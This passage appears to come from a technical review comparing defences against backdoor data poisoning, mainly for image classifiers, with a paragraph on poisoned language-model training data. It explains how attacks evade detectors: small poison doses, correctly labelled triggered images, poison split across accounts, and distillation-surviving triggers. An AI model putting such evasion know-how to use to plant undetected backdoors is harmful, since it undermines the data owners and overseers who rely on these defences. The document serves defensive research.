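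The PiDAn paper defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of genuine training samples, without saying whether it counts samples in the target class or the whole dataset. The 5% rate at which PiDAn fails must refer to the target class, which on ImageNet means 40 poisoned images beside 800 clean ones. If it referred to the whole dataset, it would mean 800 poisoned images, but PiDAn usually detected the 400 poisoned images in the main experiment, which were only 2.5% of the dataset's 16,000 clean images.

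Lowering the threshold to 2 might catch some of these cases, but it would also flag 9.8% to 13.2% of clean classes. That is two or three of the 19 clean classes in an ImageNet model, and four or five of the 42 in a GTSRB model.

Wang and colleagues reply that using fewer poisoned samples also weakens the attacks, with success rates dropping to 65% on ImageNet and 80% on GTSRB. They argue that backdoors are considered dangerous because the attacks usually succeed more than 95% of the time. They add that some stealthy attacks have used poisoning rates as high as 50%.

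Their own experiments undermine this standard. Of the 13 backdoors they removed by retraining, only two had succeeded more than 95% of the time beforehand, and five had succeeded less than 80% of the time. If those backdoors were worth removing, then a backdoor that succeeds about 80% of the time on traffic signs is worth removing too.

The reply also depends on the choice of attacks. PiDAn's index fell to 2 when the poisoned share of a class was 5%, which is 250 images in CIFAR-10. With that many, four of the six attacks that Li and colleagues measured nearly always succeeded, and Narcissus needs only a tenth as many images.

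Wang and colleagues kept class sizes fixed, so the number of poisoned images and their share of the class fell together. The results for language models suggest that attack success depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, while PiDAn's sensitivity depends on their share. If image classifiers behave the same way, an attacker facing a larger dataset could poison the same number of images and rely on the additional clean data to hide them. Nobody appears to have tested PiDAn under those conditions.

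### How the signals fade

PiDAn scores samples along the strongest direction that it has not removed. A direction's strength is the sum of the samples' squared components along it. Suppose that each poisoned sample has a squared component of 0.1 along a direction that separates poisoned samples from clean ones, and that a natural difference among the 800 clean images, such as lighting, contributes a total of 6 along another direction.

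| Poisoned images | Strength of the poisoned direction | Strength of the natural direction | What PiDAn's weights reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 6 | Poison |
| 80 | 8 | 6 | Poison |
| 40 | 4 | 6 | Lighting |

With 1,600 clean images, the natural direction would have a strength of about 12, and even 80 poisoned images would no longer be enough. The extra variance that spectral signatures rely on shrinks similarly.

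Even if PiDAn finds the right direction, it must still detect that the distribution of weights has two peaks. In Wang and colleagues' two-class ImageNet models, the likelihood ratio Jₜ was between 360 and 818 for classes with 400 poisoned images, and between 26 and 117 for clean classes. If the ratio shrank in proportion to the number of poisoned images, 40 images would give values between 36 and 82, which is within the clean range. This crude estimate agrees with the failure at 5%.

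K-means, which selects the images to delete, has a similar weakness. Splitting a single Gaussian distribution in half already reduces its total squared distance from the cluster centres by about 64%. K-means therefore separates the poisoned group only if its distance from the clean group exceeds about 0.8/√ε standard deviations of the clean weights, where ε is the poisoned fraction of the class. That distance must be about 1.4 standard deviations with 400 poisoned images among 1,200, 3.7 with 40 among 840, and 11 with 25 among 5,025.

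ABL isolates a fixed 1% of the training data, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. If only 25 images in the training set are poisoned, at least 475 of the isolated images are clean. ABL then trains the network to do worse on all 500.

ABL may still remove the backdoor. Suppose it isolates just five of the 25 poisoned images. In its second loss, each isolated image has a weight of 1/500 and each remaining image a weight of 1/49,500. The five images that train the network to unlearn the trigger therefore have about 25 times the total weight of the 20 that reinforce it.

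The greater risk is that ABL isolates no poisoned images, because Narcissus samples do not reliably have a low loss. Li and colleagues tested the full defence only down to a poisoning rate of 1%, or 20 times as many images as Narcissus needs.

A defender who has only the finished model faces a similar decline, which class subspace orthogonalisation can only partly offset.

### Cleaning a dataset and accusing a contributor

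Telltale works better against these attacks because it examines each sample's loss history. Its drawback is that it also flags clean images. The table applies Gao and colleagues' measured rates to the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of all flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (BadNets) | 2,486 | 81 | 97% |
| 250 (BadNets) | 246 | 109 | 69% |
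| 25 (Narcissus) | 24 | 305 | 7% |
| None | 0 | 620 | 0% |

The false positive rate in the Narcissus test was only 0.61%, but there are about 2,000 clean images for every poisoned one. The rate would have to fall below 0.05% for half of the flagged images to be poisoned.

Wrongly flagging 305 clean images hardly matters for cleaning the dataset, since they are only 0.6% of the data. But an owner who accused whoever supplied a flagged image of poisoning it would be wrong about 13 times out of 14.

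Counting flagged images by contributor gives better evidence. Suppose 100 people each supplied 500 images. If the false alarms were spread evenly, each person would have about three flagged images, and someone who supplied all the poison would have about 27. That would justify a closer look but not an accusation, because false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly, and a careless contributor with many blurred or mislabelled photographs could also have a high count. An attacker who divided the poisoned images among 25 accounts would add only one to each, which is too few to stand out.

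The imbalance is far greater for language models. A dataset of 260 billion tokens would contain 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. A filter that caught all 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 260,000 documents, of which fewer than one in 1,000 would be poisoned. Deleting them all would remove only 0.1% of the data, so the filter would still be well worth using. But PiDAn and Telltale wouldn't work as this filter without changes. PiDAn needs class labels, which web text doesn't have, and Telltale needs losses from many epochs, while a language model's main training usually covers each document only once or a few times.

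## Independent comparisons and attackers who know the defence

Most of the results so far come from the inventors of each defence, who chose their own attacks, datasets and settings. Abad et al. and Lin et al. each tested many defences under the same conditions. Abad et al. proposed no new defence, while Lin et al. compared 12 existing methods with one of their own.

### Fifteen defences on three datasets

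Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) and the full ImageNet. They trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and used five attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Narcissus, at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing time. They used the default settings from each defence's official code, which they acknowledge probably made several defences look worse than they are.

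Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and PDB gave the best results on MNIST and CIFAR-100. In PDB, the defender plants a second backdoor to counteract the attacker's. On MNIST, both methods reduced attack success to about 10–18% and kept clean accuracy above 90%. The table shows average attack success on CIFAR-100 at each poisoning rate. Without a defence, the five attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average, and networks trained on clean data were 79.9% accurate.

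| Defence on CIFAR-100 | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% | 62–65% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 61–65% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% | 48–55% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 47–58% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 9–13% |

The results behind these averages varied widely between attacks. NAD and PDB reduced the success rate of some simple triggers to 1% or less, but did much worse against Narcissus. Trap and Replace, which is designed to confine the backdoor to a replaceable part of the network, left Narcissus with a success rate of about 22%. ABL preserved accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, but accuracy fell to 70.0% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and to 17.9% when 20% was poisoned.

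Most defences failed on ImageNet.

| Defence on ImageNet | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 71% |
| Trap and Replace | 1.6% | 2.9% | 11.0% | 11.7% | 12–15% |
| Spectral signatures | 83.5% | 84.6% | 97.7% | No result | 14–16% |
| NAD | 42.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| ABL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.1–0.2% |

With 1,000 classes, an accuracy of 0.1% is no better than chance, so NAD and ABL ruined the networks. A ruined network probably gives every image the same label. Its attack success rate is then 100% if that label is the target class and 0% otherwise, and averaging a few such networks gives figures like 33.3% or 50%. ABL's attack success rate of 0.0% at low poisoning rates therefore doesn't show that it removed the backdoor.

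None of the defences did well on all three datasets. Only Metasift, which selects a clean subset of the data before training, both stopped the attacks and kept the network usable, but on CIFAR-100 it left networks with an accuracy of 13% or less. PDB did not finish on ImageNet within the ten-hour limit.

### When poison outnumbers the clean images

The poisoning rates in these tests are high relative to the size of a class. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so if all the poison goes to a single target class, a poisoning rate of 1% gives that class about as many poisoned images as clean ones. At 20%, it has about 20 poisoned images for each clean one. On ImageNet, where a class is about 0.1% of the data, the ratio is five to one at the lowest rate and 200 to one at the highest.

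The spectral signatures method relies on poisoned images being a minority of the target class. When they are the majority, the clean images become the outliers and the method deletes them instead. This probably explains why its results on CIFAR-100 got worse as the poisoning rate rose, although more poison should strengthen the signal as long as poisoned images are a minority. An owner could detect such an attack by counting the images in each class.

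The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about attacks that use a few dozen images. The ImageNet results for Narcissus, which poisons only images of the target class, don't add any, because the attack succeeded less than 2% of the time even without a defence.

### Testing how stable a prediction is

Lin and colleagues introduced randomized probability perturbation (RPP), which looks for training images whose predictions barely change when noise is added. A trigger is usually a strong signal, so noise should affect the prediction for a triggered image less than the prediction for a clean one. The method has four steps:

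1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Add random noise to each image three times, and record how much the network's class probabilities change.
3. Calculate the same scores for 100 trusted clean images, and use the sixth lowest as the threshold.
4. Flag every training image that scores at or below the threshold.

If p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the three samples of noise, the score is

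score(x) = ⅓ · Σ max |p(x) − p(x + εⱼ)|

where the maximum is over classes. Suppose the network gives a clean image of a cat a probability of 0.90 for "cat", and noise lowers it to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. If no other class changes by more, the score is the average of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.50, which is 0.40. A poisoned image whose largest changes are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 scores only 0.02.

The threshold guarantees a false positive rate of 6/101, or 5.9%, if new clean images come from the same distribution as the 100 trusted ones. Each new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, and the threshold flags only the lowest six. But in the tests below, the rate was as high as 23.2%. A likely reason is that the network had trained on the suspect images but not the trusted ones, so its predictions for the two sets can differ in stability even when both are clean.

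Lin and colleagues also give a condition that is supposed to guarantee detection:

‖δ‖ ≥ σ · [Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change the trigger makes to the image, σ is the strength of the noise and ζ is the detection threshold. The network gives the triggered image a probability p of belonging to the target class, and q is an upper limit on how often it assigns noisy copies of the trigger-free image to that class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

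The published proof does not establish this guarantee. It shows that a poisoned image's score is at least p − Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ). RPP flags images with low scores, so a lower limit on the score can't show that RPP will flag the image. Instead, the proof shows that, under its assumptions, RPP misses triggers smaller than the stated size. The evidence that RPP works therefore comes from its experimental results.

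### Detection on balanced and unbalanced data

Most tests use datasets with equal-sized classes, which are unusual in practice, so Lin and colleagues also used versions of CIFAR-10 with one large target class, like the MNIST datasets on which activation clustering failed. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

Class imbalance can help the attacker, because a network trained on imbalanced data already favours the large class. In a test on MNIST with a weak trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the attack succeeded 39.2% of the time on balanced data and 100% of the time at an imbalance ratio of 100.

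The next table gives detection rates followed by false positive rates on CIFAR-10. All the attacks had success rates above 90% without a defence. TED++ extends TED, and ABL here only flags samples with a low loss.

| Method | BadNets, balanced | Narcissus, balanced | Narcissus, ratio of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93.1% / 5.6% | 12.1% / 8.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| Activation clustering | 97.8% / 2.8% | 9.3% / 26.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
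| ABL | 86.4% / 3.9% | 1.8% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 2.9% |
| CT | 93.9% / 8.7% | 22.1% / 17.5% | 0.0% / 15.7% |
| ASSET | 89.9% / 17.8% | 92.1% / 4.3% | 2.0% / 1.3% |
| TED | 100% / 2.9% | 91.7% / 10.5% | 50.2% / 20.4% |
| RPP | 98.5% / 5.9% | 96.1% / 19.6% | 56.7% / 23.2% |

Activation clustering found nearly all the BadNets images but flagged a larger share of clean images than of Narcissus images. ABL's result agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that Narcissus samples have unusually high loss.

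RPP has the highest detection rate for Narcissus, but ASSET is more useful on balanced data because it flags far fewer clean images. In a CIFAR-10 dataset with 25 Narcissus images, RPP would at these rates catch 24 and flag about 9,800 clean images, while ASSET would catch 23 and flag about 2,150. At an imbalance ratio of 200, ASSET finds almost none of the poison and RPP finds just over half.

Lin and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to evade RPP. The first used a very weak trigger and made up for it by poisoning 10% of the data. RPP still found 99.7% of the poisoned images on balanced data, but only 46.5% at a ratio of 200. The second gave 20% of the triggered images their correct labels and added noise to them, to make the network less certain about triggered images. RPP found 90.0% on balanced data and 59.7% at a ratio of 200. Correctly labelling a larger share of the triggered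 images might weaken detection further.

### Hiding from detectors that use representations

About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed had been tested against an attacker who knows the defence (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). These tests matter because a defence can work well against every standard attack and still depend on a difference that an attacker can remove.

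Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, by Qi and colleagues, aim to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean representations. They only change the training data, whereas the adversarial embedding attack that Wang and colleagues tried on PiDAn had the same aim but required control of training. Both adaptive attacks include some triggered images with correct labels, as TaCT does, and use weaker and more varied triggers in the training data than at test time. The variety keeps poisoned images from forming one tight cluster, and the stronger trigger at test time keeps the attack success rate high.

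The table shows the share of poisoned images that four detectors removed from CIFAR-10, followed by attack success after retraining. Each attack used 150 mislabelled images.

| Detector | Blend | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – / 89.0% | – / 76.5% | – / 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% / 58.6% | 13.3% / 62.0% | 10.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% / 87.8% | 0.0% / 76.0% | 0.0% / 97.5% |
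| SCAn | 0.0% / 87.8% | 0.0% / 78.2% | 0.0% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% / 5.7% | 6.9% / 69.0% | 0.0% / 94.8% |

SPECTRE is the most informative case, because it removed at least 96% of the poison in all six standard attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. Its failure here comes mostly from the correctly labelled images. Without them, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poison, and attack success after retraining fell to 9.1%. A small dose doesn't explain the failure, since SPECTRE still removed 84.0% of the poison when ordinary Blend used only 50 images.

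This concealment makes the attack less successful. As the number of correctly labelled images rose from 0 to 450, Adaptive-Blend's success rate without a defence fell from 89.0% to 56.5%. Both attacks also became much easier to detect with about 1,000 mislabelled images. Even with 150 mislabelled images, a classifier given the identities of the poisoned images could still find some difference between the two groups, so the attacks reduce the separation without eliminating it.

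Defences that rely on other signals do better against Adaptive-Blend. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Telltale and CT each found more than 93% of the attack's images. ABCS, by Zhao and Wressnegger, reduced the attack's success rate to 5.7% on CIFAR-10. PiDAn would probably fail, because the attack's 150 images make up only 3% of the target class, and PiDAn missed standard attacks even at 5%.

### Backdoors that survive reuse with clean data

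In knowledge distillation, a small student network is trained to match a larger teacher network's outputs on a set of images. If those images are clean, an ordinary backdoor in the teacher does not transfer to the student, because the training never includes the teacher's response to the trigger.

In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way around this. Their attacker controls the teacher's training and looks for a pattern that already occurs in many ordinary images, such as a certain arrangement of colours in one corner or broad distribution of light and dark. The attacker labels the images with this pattern as the target class and leaves their pixels unchanged. The clean images used for distillation contain the pattern too, so the student learns the same response. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds the pattern to other images.

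On ImageNet, the BadNets, Blend and WaNet attacks each succeeded at least 99% of the time on a ResNet-50 teacher but about 0.1% of the time on its student. The two versions of the new attack succeeded 96.2% and 96.7% of the time on the student. They also worked when the student learned from a different photograph collection or from computer-generated images.

The backdoor disappears when the distillation data has no images from the target class. With images from 50 ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded on the student at least 94.7% of the time if the target class was among them and 0% if it was not. Repairing the teacher was less reliable. One pruning method completely removed the corner-patch version of the backdoor, but the version based on light and dark still succeeded at least 97% of the time.

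This attack is powerful but not especially subtle. Lee and colleagues relabelled 3% to 5% of ImageNet, which is 30 to 50 times the size of a normal class. The pattern also occurs in a similar share of ordinary test images, so the teacher should assign about 3% to 5% of them to the target class. Accuracy fell by 2.1 and 3.6 percentage points, which is about what these errors would cause. An owner without the training data could therefore look for a class that the network predicts far too often.

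### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Results for the same defence and attack can differ greatly between papers. The table compares detection rates on balanced CIFAR-10.

| Defence and attack | Lin and colleagues | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, Adaptive-Blend | 88.0% | 0.0% (Qi and colleagues) |
| Spectral signatures, Adaptive-Blend | 83.6% | 13.3% (Qi and colleagues) |
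| ASSET, Adaptive-Blend | 80.3% | 65.3% (Gao and colleagues) |
| CT, Adaptive-Blend | 86.7% | 93.5% (Gao and colleagues) |
| ASSET, Narcissus | 92.1% | 90.7% (Gao and colleagues) |
| CT, Narcissus | 22.1% | 12.0% (Gao and colleagues) |

The Narcissus results agree fairly well, but the first two rows lead to opposite conclusions. The amount of poison may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues required every attack to succeed more than 90% of the time, whereas 150 mislabelled images gave Adaptive-Blend a success rate of only 76.5%. Reaching 90% probably took more poison, which makes this attack easier to detect.

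The same poisoning rate can also mean very different shares of the target class on different datasets. Attack names are imprecise too, since "BadNets" can mean a small coloured square in one paper and a chessboard pattern in another. This matters because the strength of the trigger affects both the attack and its detection.

Defences also start with different information, and only some of them get trusted images or the true number of poisoned samples.

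Detecting most of the poisoned images does not always remove the backdoor. In Qi and colleagues' tests, spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the images poisoned by the label-consistent attack, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time after retraining.

Comparing defences within a single study avoids most of these problems, but chance can still affect their ranking. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets test on CIFAR-100 ten times for each defence. Attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was stable for most.
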